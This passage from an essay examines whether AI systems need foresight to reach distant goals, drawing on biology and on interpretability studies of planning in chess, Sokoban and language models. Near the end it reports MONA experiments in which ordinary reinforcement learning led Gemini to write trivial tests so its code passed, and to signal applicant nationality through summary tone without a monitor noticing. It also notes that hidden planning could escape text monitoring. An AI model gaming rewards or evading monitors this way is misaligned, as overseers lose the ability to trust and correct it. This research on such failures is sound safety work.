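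If the person did all the forecasting, the search would be very slow, as an exchange in the comments on Raemon's dialogue illustrates. Suppose a system proposes plans without any foresight, a person spends ten hours thinking through the consequences of each plan, and one plan in 100 million is good. Finding a good plan then takes about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. The commenter who had proposed this kind of filtering replied that the person could compare bad plans with one another, so that the search moves towards better ones, and train a neural network to imitate her judgments. That could save an enormous amount of time, but to predict her judgments on unfamiliar plans, the network would need much of her knowledge about where plans lead. The AI would then be doing some of the forecasting again.

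## Evolution, learned habits and other systems that reach distant outcomes without forecasting them

According to the third premise, the information behind a successful plan must have come from reasoning about distant consequences. Some cases in biology count against this. A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it alive into a burrow, lays her eggs beside it, seals the entrance and leaves. When the grubs hatch, they eat the cricket, which is still fresh. The wasp has gone by then, so she can't have learned from experience what the sting is good for. She doesn't need to have worked it out either, because wasps that stung this way left more offspring than wasps that didn't, and she inherited the behaviour from them.

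Arbital calls this kind of process pseudoconsequentialist. Past stings had the same effect that today's sting will have, and that effect determined which DNA survived. The process resembles foresight only while the environment stays the same. Arbital's example of a change is birth control. Natural selection does not immediately respond to it, and human DNA is still the product of an environment without it.

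Selection can spread a useful variant without any animal needing to predict anything. Suppose one wasp in a population of 10,000 carries a variant that gives her 1 per cent more surviving offspring than the others, and her descendants inherit the advantage. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1 per cent per generation. If chance doesn't eliminate the variant early on, carriers make up half the population after about 930 generations, by which time more than nine million wasps have lived.

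### Skinner's three levels of selection

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, argued that this kind of causation operates at three levels. Natural selection shapes species. Operant conditioning shapes individuals, because animals repeat rewarded behaviour. Cultures evolve because groups whose practices help them solve problems survive and pass those practices on. Skinner compared operant conditioning to a hundred million years of natural selection compressed into a very short time.

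He insisted that only past consequences matter at any level. On his account, a species has eyes because some of its ancestors saw better and were more likely to pass on the variation, not to help its members see better. Similarly, people follow a custom because groups that got their members to follow it survived, not to help their own group survive.

Selection usually builds complicated features from a series of simpler variations, each with its own survival value. Skinner noted that a trainer can do the same by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour she wants. If the intermediate steps bring no benefit, the process has nothing to select, and feedback comes only after many steps, too late to guide them.

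Species provide the best evidence against the third premise. Cultures provide the weakest, since people who invent a tool or a farming method often do think about what it will achieve. The evidence from individual learning is mixed. *What Darwin Got Wrong*, which criticizes the theories of natural selection and operant conditioning, calls the two virtually identical but reports general agreement that Skinner's account of learning is dead.

 

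That verdict concerns Skinner's theory as an account of all learning. Rats and honeybees seem to find their way with internal maps, which reward alone does not easily explain. An argument against the third premise needs only some cases in which reward alone explains the behavior.

### Dennett's ladder

In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that psychology must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence, for instance by crediting a Creator or putting clever little people at the controls of the nervous system. The same reasoning applies to foresight. If every ability to reach distant results came from earlier reasoning about distant results, the first reasoner could never have arisen. Some information about consequences must therefore have come from a process that does not forecast, so the third premise must have at least one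 exception.

Dennett later ranked creatures in four levels according to how they find behaviour that works. Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes these levels in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*.

| Creature | How it finds behaviour that works | What a bad option costs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Natural selection among inherited variants | Death, or fewer offspring |
| Skinnerian | Trying actions and repeating those that brought rewards | Injury, hunger or lost time |
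| Popperian | Testing actions in imagination first | Mostly the time spent thinking |
| Gregorian | Using language and other social tools to draw on what others have found out | Much of the cost has fallen on others |

The Popperian creature is the first that can forecast. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead". The conservation claim amounts to the view that no creature on the two lower rungs can robustly reach distant goals unless a forecaster has supplied its behaviour.

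Real animals fit the ladder only loosely. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, called his four creatures deliberate caricatures and described others, between the Skinnerian and the Popperian, that rank their options by immediate feelings of attraction or disgust. A rat that falls ill once after eating something, for example, will avoid that smell or taste. Dennett called this a "cheap substitute" for a model that involves more understanding, and noted that it is easy to fool. If an experimenter made the rat ill by other means just after it ate harmless food, it might well avoid that food from then on.

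Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett sometimes counts a creature as Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter its first attempts. Even Pavlov's dogs would meet that standard, since learning that a bell predicts food is enough to change what an animal does. Godfrey-Smith requires the creature to assess an action's consequences internally before performing it. He thinks it is unclear whether any animals except humans do so, though some mammals and birds might.

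### The wasp and the moved cricket

For decades, cognitive scientists used the digger wasp as an example of how a mindless routine can look thoughtful. Before the wasp takes a cricket into her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance and goes down alone. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes down alone again. In the usual telling, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she never took it straight in.

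In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced this account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions, but he also found wasps of the same species in another colony that dragged the cricket in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on several days, and she always changed her behaviour after seven repetitions or fewer. The modern version probably comes from a book that mentioned the Peckhams' result, but the 1963 retelling left it out.

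Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places, two to eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the pattern and took the prey in, five stopped searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards without repositioning it first.

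Another digger wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, looks after several nests at once. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced the wasp's burrows with plaster nests to change the number of caterpillars inside. They found that the wasp adjusts how much food she brings according to what she sees on one inspection visit, and that the effect can last into the next day.

The usual account therefore exaggerates how rigid these insects are. But their flexibility is not evidence of foresight, because a routine that weakened with each repetition would also free the wasp from the loop, and the sight of a nearly empty nest could trigger more hunting without the wasp anticipating that a grub will starve. Brockmann's test also concerns only what the wasp does in the next minute. Selection among earlier wasps remains the best explanation of why the wasp's sting suits grubs that have not hatched.

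### How a distant reward changes an early step

Many computer programs learn their routines by trial and error rather than inheriting them as a wasp does. Arbital's example is a Pong-playing program that may have no explicit model of what moving the paddle would do and may simply repeat whatever won before. Rewards often arrive long after the moves that led to them, so the program needs a way to credit the early moves. Many programs use a value function, which gives each situation a number estimating how much reward will follow.

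A learner moves along a corridor of five cells, with food worth 1 at the far end. It starts with a value of 0 for every cell. Each time it leaves a cell, it replaces that cell's value with any reward it has just received plus 0.9 times the value of the cell it has entered. The factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less.

| Passes completed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
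| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

On the first pass, only the last cell gains a value, because only the last step brings food. Each further pass extends value back by one cell. If cell 1 also has a side door to a snack worth 0.5, then after five passes the learner compares that with the 0.66 it has learned for walking on, and it walks on. It gives up an immediate reward for a larger one five steps away without having to represent the food or the cells in between.

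It is debatable whether the 0.66 represents a distant effect. The number depends on the food, it estimates the food's value after allowing for delay, and the learner uses it to choose. But a reward of 0.66 on the next step would produce the same number, so one cannot tell from the number alone what is coming or when.

Suppose an experimenter takes the food away while the learner watches. A person who pictured the end of the corridor would go straight to the snack. The learner's values change only when it walks, and the loss spreads back as slowly as the reward did. It therefore makes five useless trips before the value of cell 1 drops below 0.5.

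Skinner would have rejected talk of representation here. He argued that past rewards change how people behave, and that people do not store information about those rewards and look it up later. This seems too strict for a value function, since the program does look the numbers up. The 0.66 can reasonably be called a forecast of how much reward will come, but not of what will happen. The third premise fails in either case, because it concerns where the information came from, and this information came from walking down the corridor five times.

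Real animals may do more than this. Godfrey-Smith notes that much current research on conditioning considers "model-based" strategies, in which an animal uses experience to build a small internal model of what depends on what.

### The price of learning without forecasts

Selection and habit rely on real trials instead of forecasts, so they eliminate bad options only after those options fail in the world. Skinner acknowledged this limitation in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*, which states that natural selection prepares an organism "only for a future that resembles the selecting past". Operant conditioning partly corrects this by letting an individual adapt within its lifetime, but the individual still has to encounter the new circumstances and survive them.

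Learning usually takes more trials than even the corridor example suggests. If the food is there only on some days, a learner that replaces each value completely will overreact to the latest trip. It could instead move each value only a tenth of the way towards its new estimate, but then, even if the food were there every time, it would need 47 passes before the value of cell 1 reached half its final level. If the corridor ended in a fatal drop, the first pass would kill the learner before it could learn to avoid the drop.

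A rat can learn to avoid a food after one illness because natural selection has already prepared rats to connect illness with what they ate, and that preparation took many earlier trials.

Copying others does not spare a population the losses from trial and error either. Godfrey-Smith describes a model that Alan Rogers published in 1989, in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy whatever behaviour is common. Copiers do well at first because they don't lose fitness to trial and error. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and when the environment changes, they go on copying behaviour that no longer works. The population settles into a mixture of learners and copiers in which average fitness is no higher than if every animal had learned for itself.

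### New goals and familiar parts

A defender of the conservation claim can accept all this and claim only that a system needs to forecast distant consequences when its goal is new and it must succeed on the first attempt. Selection and habit have had no chance to work in that case. Yudkowsky's nanosystem is close to such a case if nobody can test it in advance. The narrower claim drops the suggestion of a universal law, but evidence could refute it.

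The forum post *Where do you get your capabilities from?* keeps the claim general by broadening "consequentialism". It counts evolution as a very inefficient consequentialist that uses the real world as its model, and argues that every known source of ability either searches by consequences or got its ability from something that did. A commenter was surprised that this could include an agent that never considers alternatives and only changes its reflexes after pain or pleasure. The broad version still implies that bad options must fail somewhere, in the world or in a model, but it gives no reason to expect any particular system to contain a forecast.

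A different objection to the narrower claim is that a goal can be new even when every part of it is familiar. A system with thirty well-practised habits can arrange them into sequences of ten in about 590 trillion ways. It could have practised only a tiny fraction of these sequences, but it might carry out many of the others at the first attempt.

Animal experiments give this idea limited support. Godfrey-Smith reports that bees trained to choose the larger of two objects still do so when both sizes are new to them, even if the smaller object is closer in size to the one rewarded in training. A learned rule can therefore apply beyond the cases it was learned from.

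New actions seem to be harder. Godfrey-Smith illustrates this with an animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch and realises that it could shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar problem using a puzzle box. Two-year-old children discovered the new way to get the reward, but the crows only repeated actions that had already been rewarded. This suggests that an animal can be skilled at familiar tasks without being able to invent a new intervention, though a single failed test does not prove that crows lack the ability.

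Habits that work separately can also fail when combined, because the value learned for each step reflects where that step used to lead. If turning left at a junction led to food in every building where the learner trained, the learner will still tend to turn left in a new building where that turn leads to a drop. Combining habits works when each one has much the same effect as before, regardless of what comes before and after it. When they interact in new ways, something has to predict the effect of the whole sequence or discover it by trying the sequence.

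Trial and error on enough varied tasks might produce a system that forecasts. Arbital points out that natural selection, which does not forecast, produced humans, who do, and some networks trained only by trial and error also plan. Such a system would reach new goals by forecasting, even though no forecasting went into making it.

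## Experiments that look for foresight inside trained networks

Biologists mostly have to infer from behaviour whether an animal forecasts. Researchers can also read and change the internal activity of an artificial network.

To look for foresight in a network, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts something, such as a chess player's move after next, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers therefore also change the internal numbers and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

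### Grandmaster chess without search

Strong chess programs normally search through many possible continuations before each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one that doesn't. Its network estimates how likely a legal move is to win from a given position. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

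The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memory cannot explain the result. This looks like success at a distant goal without foresight, since the benefit of a good move may come only many replies later.

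But the network had learned from a program that does search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish score 15.3 billion moves for 50 milliseconds each, or about 24 years of computing in total. Stockfish's look-ahead supplied the information about consequences, so the result doesn't refute the conservation claim.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data scored every forced checkmate at 100 per cent, so it could not prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five, and it sometimes switched back and forth between winning plans. Like the learner in the corridor, it had an estimate of how good its options were but not of what would come next. Whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, the program used Stockfish to check them and choose among them, so the finished player was not entirely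 free of search. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps partly because programs, unlike people, don't resign lost games.

The lack of a search program around the network also doesn't show that the network itself never looks ahead. Its 16 layers process the position one after another, and some of them could work out replies.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a comparable network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with search, but the study removed the search and examined the network alone. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

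In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, its activity at h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for instance with one piece added, that made the winning move weaker. Then they copied the activity at one square, in one layer, from the altered run into the original run. They chose alterations that affected Leela's output a lot but a weaker network's only a little, so that simple rules of thumb would miss them.

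In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had a much weaker effect, equivalent on average to a fall from 50 per cent to 37.

They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least equivalent to cutting a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe identified the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

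This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, at least in hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, the ones that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. Sacrifices were overrepresented among them, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without a sacrifice. The experiments also followed only one line of play and did not establish what procedure the network uses.

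Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. He also found evidence that it considers several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concluded that learned preferences can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

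This version of Leela's network also learned from a process that looks ahead, since it was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version. It therefore isn't evidence that foresight arises without such a process. But it is relevant to evhub's proposal to imitate a process that thinks far ahead. The network was trained to match the results of a search and came to do some of the looking ahead itself, as evhub expected of any competitive imitator.

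### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player would run into the problem.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what a move would do. It also had no search program to copy.

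Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network might plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes predicted far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

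Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these routes by building levels with a short solution and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network then solved the level by the long route.

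| What they redirected (final layer) | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's path | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Redirecting boxes worked less well in the first layer, at 56.2 per cent against 31.5 per cent for random patterns. The routes also improved when the network had extra time to compute: when the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of what it would do became steadily more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the probes could first read its routes.

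In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a network of this kind does it. Some of its internal numbers represent future pushes in a given direction. The connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

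The Sokoban experiment supports the second premise well, because the network acquired information about what its actions lead to, although nobody built that information in or rewarded it directly. The theorem on general agents shows only that an observer could recover a model from a competent agent's choices, whereas researchers found the Sokoban network using part of one.

The same experiment counts against the third premise, that reasoning about distant consequences must have produced the information. Before training, the network made no forecasts, and training selected whatever had led to reward. The designers helped by giving the network a memory shaped like the board and several rounds of computation per move, but they did not work out any solutions for it.

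However, the whole board is visible and every push has a predictable result, so the player never faces hidden circumstances. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another game, Mini PacMan, but leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it might choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse.

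Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for foresight in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They analysed its activity using a second, more readable network made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

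The researchers then suppressed these two features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at each position in the text, and it affected the final word only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. These interventions could also change the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

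That is good evidence of a plan, because the model represented a specific later word and adjusted earlier words to it. How common such plans are is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the method missed them in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Their tracing method also gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes.

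### When a readable future is not a plan

A probe can often predict a later word even when the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that if a model is writing "0, 2, 4, 6", its internal activity makes the next several numbers easy to guess.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two explanations for why a model's work at one token helps it predict later ones. In "pre-caching", the model does extra work now because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", the model works only on the next token, but the same information happens to help with later ones. The experiments found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2 and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, features useful for the next token contributed more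 to predicting later tokens than pre-cached features did, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if it represents a future word, this representation causes it to write that word, and the representation also shapes the words in between. They tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

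One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. This means the largest model planned ahead, but only by one word.

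The same models did worse on couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. However, the models did not write the rest of the second line to lead up to that rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen deleted the last word and asked for the new rhyme again, the models were no better at producing it after the altered line than after the original one. Near the end of the second line, the models mostly retrieved the sound they needed from the first.

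Two other studies copied a model's activity at the line break from one poem into another with a different rhyme, much as Jenner and colleagues had done with chess positions. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used three families of open models, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used a much smaller model.

| Model | Parameters | Source | Lines that switched to the other poem's rhyme |
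|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | Ma and Rui | 63% at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Ma and Rui | Near zero at every layer |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | Ma and Rui | Near zero at every layer |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | Jacopin | 0.9% (11 of 1,260), against 0.3% with no change |

Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at the line break in all three of their large models, but only Gemma used it there. The other two relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The figure for Gemma comes from just five pairs of prompts, and the true value could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent.

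Jacopin's poems were identical except for the word that set the rhyme, and his test could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines. He also added a feature for a chosen word at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, that word then became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end did not change. He does not claim to have refuted Anthropic's result. His models were far smaller, and he had to find features by a different method. The copying test did not depend on features, but he could use it on only one model because the others did not rhyme well enough.

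Some studies report more planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding patterns that push a model towards another rhyme. When Jacopin repeated the procedure, the rate of rhyming in one Llama model fell from 60 to 30 per cent, but a Gemma model rhymed more often. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A model can store the sound of "grab it" from the earlier text until it needs a rhyme, without representing anything it will output later. Even the switch in Gemma-3-27B could be a stored sound moving from one place to another.

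The current evidence for planning a whole line around a chosen word comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, so outsiders cannot inspect its internals to check the finding. Size seems to help within a model family, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama failed a test that the smaller Gemma passed. All these models are smaller or older than the strongest ones now in use, so the negative results may not apply to those.

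### From seven moves to far-reaching effects

Seven moves in chess, or one line of verse, is a much shorter horizon than the "hours and days" over which Yudkowsky's nanosystem would have to work. The rules of chess are also fixed, and both players can see the whole position. None of these experiments shows that a network can forecast a long chain of events in the physical world, where it would have to allow for missing information.

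The experiments also don't show that a system would need to forecast the whole chain of consequences. A chess game can last 80 moves, counting both sides, and Leela's network plays strong games on its own, although researchers have found look-ahead of at most seven moves. The network presumably also relies on good estimates of which positions are promising, and those estimates came from earlier searches and games. A system may therefore succeed at goals much more distant than anything it forecasts at one time, if it has already learned which intermediate situations lead to success. This is harder to learn for a project that nobody has attempted before.

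Language models can also extend their foresight by writing. Most of the studies above look at a single pass, the computation that produces one token, and the foresight available in one pass seems short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models while they reasoned in writing. Even with a model adapted to the tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two steps, and the model showed no precise overall plan near the start. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), signs of planning in Llama and Qwen models fell sharply with distance but grew stronger as the models wrote more. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan also varies with the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations they don't use.

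Suppose a model is planning a traveller's trip to the airport and writes that if the express is cancelled, the coach will arrive at 11.40. On later passes it reads this sentence, compares 11.40 with the time the gate closes and writes that the coach is early enough. Each pass performs only a small step, but the model and its text together have forecast whether the traveller will catch her flight. Even if a probe found no such forecast in any single pass, the whole system could still be making one.

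Written forecasts are also easier for people to inspect, if the text reflects what the model is computing. Hanna and Ameisen study unwritten planning partly because a model that was good at it could pursue a hidden aim without alerting anyone who monitors its text. They found little complex unwritten planning in Qwen-3, but larger models did more of it.

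## Training systems on short horizons to get long-horizon results

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, and the Sokoban player learned from rewards that often came many moves after the decisive push. In both cases, training carried information about later results back to earlier choices. Some safety researchers want to prevent this by training a system only on how good each single step is, while still using it for results that are months or years away. If the conservation claim is right, the foresight must then come from someone or something else.

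### Short training horizons and short-sighted systems

The horizon of a training signal is the number of later steps that count when training scores a choice. It does not determine how far ahead the system looks. If a trainer scores each chess move separately, by the chance of winning after it, the horizon is one move, but a player who works out the replies will score best. Training scored Leela's network one position at a time and Claude 3.5 Haiku, at first, one token at a time, yet both learned to represent later steps.

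The learner in the corridor had the opposite combination. It received credit for food five steps away without ever representing what was at the end.

Training on a short horizon discourages some far-sighted behaviour. *Non-myopia stories* describes a model that gives up reward now as part of a bargain with other versions of itself. Giving up reward lowers the model's score, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, works against the bargain. But this pressure ends when training ends, and it doesn't apply to a bargain that happens to raise the score.

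### Copying someone who looks ahead

One way to use a short horizon is imitation. Developers collect examples of how a person or group that plans well acts in many situations, then train a model to act the same way. The score for each step depends only on how closely the model's action matches the expert's, not on whether the plan worked. evhub's 2021 proposal used this approach. Developers would copy the experts instead of employing them because a copy can be much faster, and because nobody could assemble a group as large as the one evhub had in mind.

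In situations the examples cover, the expert has already done the forecasting. In a new situation, the model may have to forecast for itself, like the program that copied a travel agent's advice. In the 2021 thread, dxu objected on this basis that a copy good enough to be useful also captures whatever made the original dangerous.

Suppose an expert makes 200 decisions in a project. Habit is enough for 196 of them, but each of the other four is a choice between two options that requires foresight. A model that has learned the expert's habits and guesses on those four will match the expert on 198 decisions on average, or 99 per cent, but it will get all four right only one time in sixteen. A high imitation score is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and developers who keep training until the model also gets the last 1 per cent of decisions right are training it to forecast.

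evhub accepted that the copy would forecast and disputed only the danger. Defenders of imitation answer that the copy plans within the expert's situation. If the expert is designing a bridge, the copy reasons about traffic and corrosion decades ahead, but it makes no plans about its own training or the computers it runs on unless the expert would. Critics reply that imitating a complicated thinker is itself a complicated task. The model has to decide which calculations to make and in what order, so it already plans for an end that the expert never had, namely a good imitation.

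Another answer is to copy only small pieces of work, such as a person's replies to short questions, so that no piece requires much foresight. This produces an assemblage like the one TekhneMakre described, where the forecasting comes from how the pieces fit together.

### Choosing each act by a supervisor's approval

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the name "act-based agents" for imitation and some related ideas. Arbital's *Act based agents* covers systems that do what their user would do, what the user would approve of, or what serves the user's short-term preferences.

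Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the approval-based version, in which an agent called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Distant results affect the choice only through Hugh, who should rate an action highly if he expects it to have good consequences.

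Christiano accepted that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and thought this was partly why they would be robust. Arthur doesn't take an action if Hugh can't see how it helps. This rules out schemes Hugh wouldn't understand, but also a brilliant chess move that looks to him like a blunder. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by the ability of whichever of the two is weaker.

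Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad the possible outcomes are. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to rate driving onto a bridge that collapses very badly and to penalise too much caution only slightly. If an unnecessary wait earns 0.995, waiting has an expected rating just above 0.995, compared with 0.99 for driving, so Arthur waits.

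Christiano suggested several ways to raise the limit on foresight. Since Arthur only predicts what Hugh would say, the imagined Hugh can have far more time than the real one, as well as powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. But this gives much of the forecasting back to the AI. If Hugh needs two days to judge a decision and Arthur makes one every second, Arthur makes 172,800 decisions while Hugh judges one. Arthur has to predict nearly all of the verdicts, and when a verdict depends on whether a bridge would hold, he needs to know about the bridge to predict it.

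Hugh could also rate smaller decisions. In a chess program, he might judge which line the program should examine next rather than which move it should play. The program could then play much better than Hugh, because he only needs to recognise good searching, and the search forecasts how the game will go.

Finally, Hugh can use other act-based agents to help him judge. Christiano thought that users would have to roughly match their systems intellectually, but that a person could take days to evaluate what an AI had decided in seconds. When other agents help Hugh judge, the foresight belongs to him and those agents together, much as Gao treated a person and a tool as one agent.

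### Scoring the steps of the work

A third approach is process feedback, in which AI developers score each step of a model's work. Scoring only the final answer can reward faulty work, just as a teacher who marks only the answer to an algebra problem will reward a pupil whose two mistakes cancel out.

The teacher may not need to forecast anything to do this, because if every line follows from the one before, the answer is correct even if the teacher didn't know it in advance. But valid steps may not bring the pupil any closer to an answer. If each of ten lines allows four valid moves and only one of the four makes progress, a pupil who picks valid moves at random finishes about once in a million attempts. To reward steps for being useful as well as valid, the teacher needs some idea of which ones lead towards the answer.

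How training uses the scores also matters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that developers who score every step often still train the model to maximise the total. The model can then be rewarded for a step because it makes later high scores easier to get. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents this by using each score to train only the step it belongs to.

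In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps, E means the expected value, and γ is a discount of at most 1, like the corridor learner's 0.9. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a supervisor's judgement:

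r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is again the immediate reward. The second is the supervisor's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She gives it without seeing what the action leads to.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built three environments to test whether MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. Each environment made such a strategy available.

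In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested its program only on a list that was already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

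The approval score did little to encourage varied tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. The MONA model presumably wrote varied tests because it had already learned from human programmers what tests look like. Some of the foresight therefore came from those programmers, and the method only avoided training it out of the model.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA roughly reached this score. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although a monitor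 that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained this way had learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one.

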